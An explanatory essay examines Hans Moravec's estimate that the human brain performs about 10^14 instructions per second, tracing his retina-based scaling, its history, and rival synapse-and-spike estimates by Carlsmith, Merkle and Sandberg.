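# Hans Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and whether semiconductors can match it

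## How a brain's work can be counted in computer operations

Hans Moravec is a roboticist who joined Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute in 1980. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that a computer carrying out 100 trillion instructions per second could match the overall behaviour of a human brain. He expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

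Moravec got his figure by comparing the retina with machine-vision programs that do a similar job, then scaling up to the whole brain. Other people have started from synapses, single neurons or molecules, and their results differ by many powers of ten, partly because they disagree about brains and partly because they count different things, in different units, under the same name. The fullest attempt to sort this out is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts.

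### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. Branches called dendrites extend from its body and receive signals from other neurons. A long fibre, the axon, carries signals away and splits at its end into many terminals. Each terminal meets another cell, usually at a dendrite, across a very narrow gap in a junction called a synapse.

The signals are electrical for most of their route. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms different inside and outside, which holds the interior at around −70 millivolts. Incoming signals nudge this voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold, typically near −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in and the voltage briefly shoots up. This pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon to the terminals, where it can trigger the release of chemicals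 that cross the gap and open channels in the receiving neuron, nudging that neuron's voltage. Modellers often summarise the size and direction of the nudge as one number per synapse, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the past activity of the two neurons, which is a large part of learning.

Carlsmith regards this much as basically settled science. Brains also signal in other ways. Some chemicals diffuse to whole groups of cells, some neurons have direct electrical connections, and non-neuronal cells called glia, long thought to do only maintenance, may also take part. Researchers disagree about how much computing these other kinds of signaling would add.

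The usual count of neurons in the human brain is 86 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, places about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, so an estimate that covers only the cortex leaves out about four in five. The 86 billion figure comes from a 2009 study of four brains, all male. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reworked the statistics and found that so small a sample can only place the average somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. Roberto Lent's group had used the same counting technique on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of about 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion, which meets Goriely's range only at 73 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, nonetheless defended the usual figure and answered the criticism of the sample size. The disagreement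 hardly matters for estimating computing power, because the highest and lowest of these figures differ by a factor of only 1.6.

Synapses are harder to count because they are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, are visible only under an electron microscope, and begin to decay soon after death. Most of the estimates that Carlsmith found give an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, and between 10^14 and 10^15 in the whole brain. Each synapse joins two neurons, so *On human nanoscale synaptome*, a paper from 2024, halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron to avoid counting each synapse twice. Moravec worked with 100 billion neurons, which is a little high by current counts, and 100 trillion (10^14) synapses, which is at the bottom of the current range. He used neither number in his main calculation, which scaled by volume.

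### Instructions, floating-point operations and what they leave out

10^14 is a 1 followed by fourteen zeros, and an "order of magnitude" is a factor of ten. Most disagreements about the brain's computing power are about orders of magnitude, so readers can usually ignore a factor of two.

Moravec measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a very basic processor step. His *Rise of the Robots* gives the examples of adding two 10-digit numbers and storing the result at a specified place in memory. His figure for the brain is 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

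Most later writers use FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. One such operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer holds in a form like scientific notation, as a set of digits together with an exponent. (FLOPs without the "/s" are a quantity of work, and FLOP/s are a speed.)

There is no fixed conversion rate between the two units. An instruction that stores a number in memory does no arithmetic, while a single instruction on a modern chip can trigger many multiplications at once. Anders Sandberg, commenting alongside Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that a MIPS rating also depends heavily on the test program and the processor's design, since some processors use many simple instructions where others use fewer complicated ones. Moravec replied that he used MIPS only as "a convenient common notation".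 He had taken his ratings for recent machines from standard benchmark suites, counting one point on the Spec95 suite, for example, as 40 MIPS, and he found that the suites usually agreed to within a factor of two. His MIPS figures therefore measure how quickly a machine runs typical programs, not the literal number of instructions it executes per second.

Sandberg thought the problem was tolerable because the estimates would be accurate only to an order of magnitude anyway. Carlsmith lists Moravec's figure alongside other estimates as 10^14 calculations per second, and says he has not investigated how the various units compare with FLOP/s. Treating one instruction as roughly one FLOP seems reasonable for an estimate to about the nearest power of ten, but it is too imprecise to show that a computer exceeds Moravec's figure by a factor of two.

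A chip's speed rating also depends on numerical precision. A standard floating-point number takes up 32 bits (binary digits), a half-precision number takes 16, and some hardware works with fewer. Low-precision arithmetic takes fewer computing resources, so the same chip can have several speed ratings, and a rating that omits the precision is incomplete. The brain probably doesn't need much precision. In a 2015 study that Carlsmith cites, Bartol and colleagues inferred at least 4.7 bits of information per synapse, which corresponds to about 26 distinguishable strengths. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit operations would be adequate.

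A computer that matched the brain would also need enough memory. Moravec assumed one byte (8 bits) per synapse, which for 10^14 synapses comes to 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. He noticed that this fitted a long-standing pattern in computer design. Machines tend to have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, so they need about a second to run through their whole memory once. Other assumptions lead to much larger requirements. Eugene Izhikevich reported that the synaptic weights in his brain simulation would have filled 10,000 terabytes, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He did not have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

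Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and processor, is a separate limit. If a program had to read each of Moravec's 10^14 bytes once per second, the hardware would have to move 100 terabytes per second, however fast it did arithmetic. Brains avoid much of this traffic because they store long-term memory where they compute. As Carlsmith understands it, FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in AI and brain modelling. His own estimates assume adequate memory and bandwidth, and he warns that they are not enough on their own to tell which actual computers could do a brain's work.

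### What "matching the brain" can mean

"The computing power of the brain" can mean at least three different quantities, though people often talk about it as if it were one number.

The lowest of them is the least computing that could match human task performance by any method. Only inputs and outputs count. One of Carlsmith's examples is reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it. The program's method can have nothing in common with how a programmer thinks.

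One could instead estimate the computing power needed to do the same tasks in a brain-like way, for instance with simulated neurons that exchange simulated spikes. This added requirement can only raise the estimate or leave it unchanged. The size of any increase depends on how closely the method must resemble the brain's, and Carlsmith sees no obvious level of similarity that would give a single number.

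Emulation is even more demanding, because it means reproducing the inner workings of one particular brain, and a generic model that performs as well as people generally do would not be enough. The computing power required depends almost entirely on how much detail has to be kept. In a 2008 study of whole brain emulation, Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave figures from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of populations of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for a model of the random behaviour of individual molecules.

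Moravec rated animals and machines by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic their behaviour. He told Sandberg that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". His figure is about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind very efficient programs that imitate the combined function of groups of about a thousand neurons. Evidence that no efficient program can do the job of such a group would therefore count against his claim, but a demonstration that a faithful simulation of the brain needs far more than 10^14 operations per second would not.

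Nobody knows how to measure the least amount of computing needed directly, and Carlsmith explains why with an analogy. Suppose a town wants a brick bridge over its river, and the only bridge anyone can study is an old one. If the old bridge is made of 100,000 bricks, that many are enough, but the planners can't tell from the count how few would do, because the old bridge may use more than it needs. If the old bridge is made of steel, they can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. But asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge makes little sense until someone explains what the comparison is for.

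The brain is like the steel bridge. A sound estimate based on it gives an amount of computing that would be enough, given the right software, but the true minimum could be much lower. However, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, expected that on at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, the brain's figure would also be near the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

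### Functional and mechanistic estimates

Moravec's estimate is a functional one. The method takes a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, finds how much computing the machine uses, and scales up:

computing for the whole brain = computing for the part × (size of the whole ÷ size of the part)

"Size" can be volume, mass or number of neurons, and the choice affects the answer. The method has the advantage of requiring no theory of how neurons work. If the program does everything the tissue does, the count of operations already includes every mechanism in the tissue, known or unknown. The method's two weak points are the assumptions that the program does everything the tissue does and that the chosen part is typical of the rest.

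A mechanistic estimate counts the operations needed to model the brain's components. The most common form multiplies the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second by the number of operations needed to model one arrival. More elaborate versions add operations for working out when each neuron fires, for learning and for other kinds of signalling. The difficulty is deciding which biological details matter. Carlsmith's rule is that a process inside a cell affects task performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. Under this rule, a model that reproduces those signals correctly can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

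The rule is sensible but hard to apply. Researchers cannot record from all of a neuron's synapses at once, and outside the sensory and motor systems they mostly do not know what task a given circuit performs. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Better instruments might not be enough. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscientific methods to a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe and alter anything. The methods still failed to give a meaningful account of how the chip processes information.

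Because the evidence is thin, two people can agree on every experiment and still arrive at very different totals, depending on where they put the burden of proof. Carlsmith found that some experts start from simple models that have had some success and ask for a reason to add detail, while others start from the full biophysical complexity of the cell and ask for a reason to leave anything out.

### Running a system and training it

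All of these estimates are for running a finished system and exclude the computation needed to produce it. In machine learning, training means running a program repeatedly on examples while adjusting its internal settings, which can take an enormous amount of computation. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^10 FLOPs to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOPs to train, a billion times as many. On a computer that sustained 10^14 FLOP/s, the classification would take a ten-thousandth of a second and the training about 28 hours. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, trained on roughly five million games.

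Training a system involves running it many times, so a system that takes more computation to run will usually take more to train. Running a system requires a certain speed, measured in FLOP/s, while training it requires a total number of FLOPs, which a fast machine can complete in days or a slow one in years.

Moravec made the same distinction between training a program and running it in 1998. He observed that each animal has to learn for itself, whereas anyone can copy a trained program. He imagined large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as any that would fit in a robot, working through the training data and passing the results to large numbers of robots with modest processors. His figure of 100 million MIPS is for the robot's processor. A home computer of that speed might run a program with human abilities, if one were available, but still be far too slow to have trained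 it.

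## Moravec's estimate, from the retina to the whole brain

To make a functional estimate, Moravec needed a part of the nervous system whose job a machine could already do. He chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers can reach it easily, even in living animals, and understand its job better than that of most neural circuits. Robot builders had spent about thirty years writing programs that do similar work on camera images. Moravec was one of them, so he knew how much computation such programs required.

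### The calculation

A human retina has about 100 million neurons of five kinds. Light-sensitive cells feed horizontal and bipolar cells, amacrine cells link the bipolar cells to one another, and ganglion cells collect the results. There are about a million ganglion cells, and their fibres make up the optic nerve. According to Moravec, each fibre signals how light intensity in one small patch of the image differs from place to place (an edge) or from moment to moment (usually motion). He therefore counted the retina's output as a million edge or motion detections per image, at about ten images a second.

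Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to make one such detection. The rest is multiplication:

- 1 million detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions per image
- 100 million instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, for the retina
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 (the size of the brain divided by the size of the retina) = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the brain

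A much older timing gives a number similar to the 100 instructions. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, considered a simple filter that makes edges stand out by subtracting from each point of a picture the average brightness of its surroundings. On a PDP-10, the standard computer of AI laboratories at the time, a carefully hand-written version took at least 10 seconds to process a picture of 256 by 256 points. The PDP-10 executed roughly a million instructions per second, so the filter used about 150 instructions per point. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, wrote that a detection takes "a few hundred" instructions. At 300 instructions, the retina would come to 3,000 MIPS, so the 1998 figure is at the low end of his own range, by a factor of perhaps three.

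The rate of ten images a second is also a simplification. Moravec knew in 1976 that the eye notices faster flicker, but he attributed this to special circuitry that he left out of the count.

By 1998, he also had some evidence from other vision programs, which he listed by the computing power they needed. A program could track a white line on a mottled background with 1 MIPS and follow a road with 100 MIPS. Programs that picked out three-dimensional objects in clutter took about an hour at 10 MIPS, which suggested that they would take a few seconds at 10,000 MIPS. The list stopped there because nobody had run much more elaborate experiments. His figure for the brain is 10,000 times higher than the last figure on the list, and beyond that point it rests only on scaling up from the retina.

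### Scaling by volume or by neurons

Moravec scaled his retina estimate up to the whole brain by volume. He took the brain as 1,500 cubic centimetres and the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Those dimensions give the retina at most 0.05 cubic centimetres, a 30,000th of the brain, so he must have had a smaller patch in mind to arrive at a ratio of 100,000. In a passage from his *Scientific American* article, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, he put the retina's processing circuitry at 0.02 grams and the brain at 75,000 times that weight. In 2000 he described the circuitry as a tenth of a millimetre thick and two centimetres wide, which gives a ratio of roughly 40,000 to 50,000. He rounded each result to about 100 million MIPS. The ratios differ by a factor of about three, which is tolerable for an estimate of this kind.

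Scaling by the number of neurons instead makes a much bigger difference. The retina has 100 million neurons and the brain, in Moravec's figures, has 100 billion. The ratio is only 1,000, so the total falls to 10^12 instructions per second, a hundredth of his estimate.

The two results differ because they imply different amounts of computing per brain neuron. Moravec's estimate of a billion instructions per second for the retina works out to 10 for each of its 100 million neurons, while 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain works out to 1,000 for each of its 100 billion neurons. By scaling with volume, Moravec assumed that the average neuron in the brain does a hundred times as much computing as the average neuron in the retina.

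In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explained that he made this choice because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. A larger neuron has room for more synapses, so it is reasonable to credit it with more computation. However, volume also includes the long fibres that carry signals from one place to another, and it isn't obvious that a cubic millimetre of fibres computes as much as a cubic millimetre of retina. The Foresight Institute post raised this among other quibbles, took off a factor of ten and settled on 10 to 100 trillion operations per second.

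In a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) wrote that most of the brain remains mysterious but that all its neurons seem to work about as hard as those in the visual system. Scaling from the retina to the whole brain depends on this premise, which he offered as an impression. Elsewhere that year he called the scaling step "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

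### How the figure changed between 1974 and 1998

The estimate of 10^14 was Moravec's third. He traced the series back to the early 1970s, when he was trying to get a computer to see in stereo and found the PDP-10 far too slow. To estimate how much faster it would have to be, he compared the number of switching operations in the brain with the number in computer circuits. His answer, which he first wrote up in 1974, was about 10^12 operations per second.

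The 1976 essay has a detailed version of this argument. Moravec measured the power of any device, living or not, by how many different states it could move into and how quickly. If a device can go to any of *N* equally likely states in time *t*, its power is

power = log₂(*N*) ÷ *t*, in bits per second

He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing, and each able to change once per millisecond. That makes 40 billion bits a thousand times a second, or 4 × 10^13 bits per second. He then counted the combinations of instruction, register and memory location that the PDP-10 could choose from in one microsecond, which came to 27 bits. He reduced this to 8.5 million bits per second because many different sequences of instructions lead to the same result. He put the gap between the brain and the PDP-10 at a factor of about a million, though his printed figures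 differ by a factor of about five million. A million PDP-10s together execute about 10^12 instructions per second.

This method measures how unpredictably a device could behave, which has very little to do with how much useful work it does. A brain in which every neuron switched at random each millisecond would get the maximum score while achieving nothing. Moravec described his assumptions as "not unassailable". He assumed, among other things, that neurons are simple two-state devices and that the processing takes place in neurons and their connections, with no important part of it in molecules inside the cells.

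He supported the result with a second calculation in the same essay, which was clearly an early version of the 1998 estimate. It again started from a million optic nerve fibres and ten images a second. He judged that the visual cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons needed for one simple operation on the image, and he assumed that each layer does as much computation as the retina. The visual system would then perform 10,000 simple operations on million-point images every second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. He reduced this by a factor of about ten because a flexible program would not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture, and ended with 100,000 PDP-10s. This figure covered only vision, whereas the switching argument covered the entire brain, and the two agreed less closely than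 he implied when he summarised a later version as "a factor of one million derived in two different ways".

That later version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), also describes how the gap slowed his work. His program for steering a vehicle around obstacles needed several minutes of computing per picture, and he often had to process tens of pictures to tell whether a change had helped.

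Moravec's adviser at the time was John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy presumably wrote an unsigned critique, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), since the surviving file bears his initials. Its most telling point is that if speed were all that was missing, Moravec should already have been able to demonstrate human-quality vision on a single picture, slowly. If the visual system applies a thousand simple operations to an image, and a PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each, the machine could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or a little under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

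The objection is a good one, and it also applies to the 1998 estimate. Moravec could time programs only for the first stage of vision, because nobody had written programs for the later stages. He had to assume that those stages needed about as much computation per layer, or per cubic centimetre, as the first. His own difficulties suggest part of an answer to McCarthy. A researcher who must wait hours to test each change will find good programs slowly, so the lack of programs in 1976 may have been partly a result of slow machines. Even so, the computation needed for the later stages had not been measured.

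By the mid-1980s Moravec was writing *Mind Children* (1988), and he redid the calculation more carefully, starting from the retina's known function. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) repeated the book's figures of a billion computations per second for the retina and 10,000 times as many, or ten trillion (10^13), for the whole brain.

The origin of the factor of 10,000 is unclear. In 2004 Moravec recalled that he had extrapolated by neuron count, but the counts he published in 1998 give a factor of 1,000 and a total of 10^12. To get 10,000 from a retina of 100 million neurons, the brain would need a trillion neurons. On a logarithmic scale, 10,000 is halfway between the ratio by neurons and the ratio by volume, so a compromise between the two would produce it. Either his recollection leaves out a step or he was using different counts in 1988.

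For the 1998 version he switched to volume, and the total rose to 10^14.

| Written | Starting point | Scaled up by | Whole brain, operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1976 | 40 billion neurons, each able to switch 1,000 times a second | no scaling | about 10^12 |
| 1988 | retina, 10^9 per second | 10,000 | 10^13 |
| 1998 | retina, 10^9 per second | 100,000 (volume) | 10^14 |

The retina figure hardly changed over this period. Even the 1976 timing implies about 1.6 billion instructions per second for one simple operation on ten images of a million points each. The tenfold rise in the whole-brain estimate between 1988 and 1998 came entirely from the scaling step, without any new measurement of what any other part of the brain does. A reader who fully accepts the retina figure could still defend any total from 10^12 to 10^14.

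### What 1,000 instructions per neuron would have to do

Moravec intended his 1,000 instructions per second per neuron for programs that imitate whole groups of about a thousand neurons, and the retina calculation shows how that could work. On average, 100 neurons contribute to each ganglion cell's output. The vision program replaces all of them with 100 instructions per image, or one instruction per neuron, ten times a second. It calculates the brightness difference directly from the picture, since one instruction per neuron is too few to simulate a bipolar cell.

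Moravec was more generous in his estimate for the rest of the brain. He assigned each group of a thousand neurons a million instructions per second (1 MIPS), about the speed of the PDP-10 on which he did his early vision research. This sounds like more than 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, though the two rates are the same. Whether that rate is enough depends on what the neurons do, which nobody knew outside a few well-studied circuits.

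Moravec noted that almost all nervous systems contain groups of this size. He also noted that an insect's genome, at a few hundred million bits, is large enough to specify the connections of each of the insect's hundred thousand neurons. The human genome has only a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons, too few to specify each neuron's connections. He inferred that the human brain consists largely of regular structures, which learning then shapes by trimming neurons away. If so, programmers might need to work out only a modest number of designs and could use each one many times.

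But learning also makes the groups different from one another, and using those differences takes computing power. By Moravec's numbers, a group of a thousand neurons has a million synapses, so its million instructions per second allow one instruction per synapse per second. An edge detector can apply the same small calculation at every point of the image without looking up individual settings. A program that did the job of memory-storing tissue would have to look up many individual settings, and it would run out of instructions unless it used only a small share of those settings at any moment.

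An earlier argument of Moravec's makes large savings look less likely. In 1976 he pointed out that the few nervous systems for which biologists had wiring diagrams, such as the locust's flight controller, were efficiently designed. He thought this unsurprising, because useless neurons consume energy and natural selection would tend to remove them. If neurons are rarely wasted, a program can't save much by leaving out useless ones. It has to do the same job in a different way. That is possible in principle, because a processor can do in one step some things that are very awkward for neurons, such as adding two long numbers. How often it is possible is an empirical question, and Moravec had worked it out only for the retina.

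Moravec used the same rate to compare machines with animals. At 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, a housefly with 100,000 neurons comes to 100 MIPS, the computing power of Navlab, a self-driving vehicle built at Carnegie Mellon. For larger animals he based his estimates on brain weight, and put a rat's gram of neural tissue at about 50,000 MIPS. He did not test whether Navlab could do what a fly does, so the comparisons add no evidence for the rate.

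### The memory check

Moravec thought two other comparisons supported his total. One was that his estimates of 100 million megabytes of memory and 100 million MIPS give the brain one megabyte for each MIPS, the same ratio as a typical computer.

The ratio of memory to speed had held for a long time. Moravec observed that the earliest electronic computers had a few thousand bytes of memory and did a few thousand calculations per second, that medium-sized machines in 1980 had a million of each, and that supercomputers in 1990 had a billion of each. He attributed this to buyers, who ask whether the next dollar would be better spent on speed or on memory, and who find a machine unpleasantly slow if it takes much longer than a second to go through its memory once.

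If that is the explanation, though, the ratio comes from the habits of computer buyers, and there is no strong reason to expect brains to share it. Moravec saw this difficulty and suggested that the ratio in computers instead depends on the brain, because people configure computers to suit human reaction times. He also listed machines that depart from the ratio because they work at other speeds. Audio and video processors have many MIPS per megabyte, while time-lapse security cameras have many megabytes per MIPS. He suspected that flying insects, which react faster than people, have more MIPS than megabytes.

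The ratio also varies widely among ordinary computers, including his own example, the Macintosh. The original 1984 model had half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, while the last model with the same speed had four megabytes, a 32-fold difference in the ratio. For a brain with 100 million megabytes, the two ratios would predict 400 million and 12.5 million MIPS, respectively.

The memory figure is also uncertain. Moravec guessed at one byte per synapse ("lets say one byte's worth"), and the brain may have up to ten times as many synapses as he assumed. With 10^15 synapses, the same rule would give a billion MIPS. The check could perhaps have exposed a thousandfold error, but it can't help to choose between his 1988 and 1998 figures.

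### The chess check

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. The machine had 256 special-purpose chess chips controlled by a 32-processor computer, and it examined 200 million positions per second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec calculated that an ordinary computer would have needed 200 million × 16,000 = 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second, or about 3 million MIPS, to search as fast. This rating applied only to chess, and for other tasks Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer of about 1,000 MIPS.

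Three million MIPS is about 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. He reasoned that human brains did not evolve for chess, so even Kasparov could apply only part of his brain's power to it. He thought an efficiency of 1/30 was plausible for Kasparov, probably the best player ever, but for hardly anyone else. That efficiency would explain why a 3-million-MIPS machine played about as well as Kasparov.

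The only basis for the 1/30 is the estimate it is meant to support. If Moravec had kept his 1988 figure of 10^13, Deep Blue would have had about a third of the brain's power, and he could have said that a chess genius uses a third of his brain on the game. With a figure of 10^15, the fraction would be about 1/300, which is no less believable. The check would have counted against his figure for the brain only if it had been well below Deep Blue's rating, as the 10^12 of the 1970s was. Even then, he could have replied that Deep Blue's method was wasteful.

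That reply would have had some merit, because the rating measures the computing that Deep Blue's method used, which may be far more than the minimum needed to play equally good chess. Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of moves, but later programs played at grandmaster level on mobile phones while searching far fewer positions. If such a program examined 20,000 positions per second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate, and used 16,000 instructions per position, it would need 320 MIPS. A more selective program probably does more work on each position, but even with ten times as many instructions it would need only 3,200 MIPS. If one kept Moravec's factor of 1/30 and treated these programs as near-equals of the best human players, the brain would have a rating between about 10,000 and 100,000 MIPS, which is roughly the level of a rat on his own scale.

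It would be wrong to conclude that a human brain does no more computing than a rat's. Moravec's figure of 10^14 for the brain could still be right if people are thousands of times less efficient at chess than he supposed. But then the match between Deep Blue and Kasparov no longer supports the retina calculation, since a much slower machine with a better program could have achieved a similar result.

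Moravec's remarks about arithmetic also support this point. He gave the example of William Shanks, who spent several years computing 707 digits of pi by hand, published them in 1873 and got every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer took a few months to compute more than a billion digits. Moravec rated a person's general-purpose calculating ability at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction per second. By that measure, people use less than one part in 10^14 of the power he attributed to their brains when calculating. He put the fraction at 1/30 for chess and, in effect, at one for detecting edges. To use chess as a check on his estimate, he would have needed a way to measure Kasparov's efficiency without starting from a figure for the whole brain.

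## Estimates from counting synapses and spikes

Moravec's total depends heavily on how he scaled up from the retina. The main rival is the mechanistic method, which people usually apply by counting the spikes that arrive at synapses:

computing for the whole brain = number of synapses × average spikes per second × operations per arrival

Carlsmith collected estimates of this kind that range from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second, though the units vary. The estimates use nearly the same method, and most of the spread comes from different synapse counts and firing rates. An error in the method would affect all of them, so any agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

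### The basic calculation

Carlsmith takes the brain to have 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses per second.

In the simplest model, each spike arriving at a synapse requires one operation, which adds the synaptic weight to a running total for the receiving neuron. Artificial neural networks also multiply each input by its weight. But a spike is either present or absent, so the program would only multiply by one or zero, and it can skip that step. At one operation per spike arrival, the estimate for the brain is between 10^13 and 10^15 FLOP/s.

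Moravec's 10^14 is in the middle of this range. The method also gives his figure of 1,000 instructions per second for a neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second. He reached that figure from a quite different starting point, so the match is encouraging. But it does little to favor 10^14 over his 1988 figure of 10^13, which is also within the range.

Recent microscopy supports the usual estimate of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a reconstructed cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or roughly 4,400 synapses per neuron. At that average, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would have about 4 × 10^14 synapses, but a sample of mouse cortex is an unreliable guide to human neurons, most of which lie outside the cortex.

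The other two inputs are much less secure. The table shows how the total changes with them, using 10^14 to 10^15 synapses throughout.

| Average spikes per second | FLOP/s at 1 operation per arrival | FLOP/s at 100 operations per arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10^13 to 10^14 | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| 1 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| 10 | 10^15 to 10^16 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| 100 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^18 to 10^19 |

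One reason to allow more than one operation is that a spike opens channels that let current flow for some milliseconds, and the shape of that current can affect when the receiving neuron fires. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer whose estimate Carlsmith discusses, allowed 40 FLOPs to reproduce a response lasting 20 milliseconds. Synapses are also unreliable, and the chance that a spike triggers any release of chemicals at a given site ranges from under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent. Carlsmith guesses that a program could imitate this with little computation by using a random draw, but the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him it was an open question whether the brain uses the randomness in more complicated ways. Carlsmith settled on 100 FLOPs as a high figure, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves room for anything else the simple model misses.

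### How often neurons fire

Many older estimates assumed that neurons fire about 100 times per second. Some neurons can fire faster, but most rates recorded in living animals are between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second.

Energy use provides a separate check on firing rates, because a neuron has to pump charged atoms back across its membrane after every spike. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. When he chose all his assumptions to minimize the energy per spike, he got 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body does.

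Recordings may also exaggerate the average firing rate, because an electrode is more likely to pick up a busy neuron than a quiet one. By one estimate, over 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. Carlsmith gave most weight to the energy calculations and chose 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. The experts he consulted tended to use 1 to 10. He thinks 10 is possible, but only if Lennie's estimate is off by a factor of ten to a hundred.

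Zanichelli and colleagues applied similar reasoning to the fruit fly. They estimated the energy available to its brain from its oxygen consumption and found that, even if spikes used all of it, the brain's roughly 140,000 neurons could average at most about four spikes per second each. The brain has about 50 million synapses, so counting one operation each time a spike reaches a synapse, it would need at most about 2 × 10^8 operations per second. Moravec rated a housefly at 10^8 instructions per second, so the two methods give similar results for insects as well as for people.

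### Merkle, Sandberg and Kurzweil

In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle began with the usual method, multiplying 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 10^16 synapse operations per second. He then asked how many nerve impulses the brain's energy supply could support.

Many axons have a fatty insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and an impulse travels by jumping from gap to gap. Electrically, a gap and the insulated stretch beside it act as a capacitor, which discharges and recharges as the impulse passes. Merkle put the capacitance at 9 × 10^-13 farads and the voltage at 0.11 volts, so each jump costs

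½ × capacitance × voltage² = ½ × (9 × 10^-13) × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules

He took the brain's total consumption as 25 watts and assumed that about 10 watts of this went to useful computation. Ten watts is enough for 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

To convert jumps into synapse operations, he needed the distance between synapses. People can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, and a signal takes about one millisecond to cross a synapse, so it can cross at most 100 synapses in that time. The signal travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. That makes one synapse per millimetre, so the brain can perform about 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second.

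Merkle described this as only slightly smaller than 10^16. But at 5 × 10^-15 joules each, 10^16 operations per second would consume 50 watts, twice what he gave for the entire brain. His energy calculation suggests that his firing rate was too high. With 10^15 synapses, 10 watts would support two spikes per second, which is much nearer to Lennie's result than Merkle's figure of ten.

The weak step in Merkle's calculation is the spacing between synapses. He derived it from synapses that a signal crosses one after another, but an axon branches and delivers each spike to a thousand or more terminals. If the terminals are much less than a millimetre apart, the energy for one jump delivers a spike to several of them, and the brain has enough energy for more synapse operations than he calculated. Merkle also made a retina estimate like Moravec's, but with 100 images per second instead of ten, and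 scaled it by neuron count to get 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. He concluded that the brain's raw power was between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second.

In the 1998 peer commentary on Moravec's paper, Anders Sandberg based his estimate on groups of neurons. The cortex appears to consist of small columns of about 100 neurons each, and Sandberg counted roughly 10^8 columns. He assumed that each column connects to about one per cent of the others, or 10^6, which makes 10^8 × 10^6 = 10^14 links. At 100 spikes per second on each link and one instruction per spike, the total is 10^16 instructions per second, or 10^10 MIPS. This is a hundred times Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second, which Sandberg's method would also give if each link carried one spike per second.

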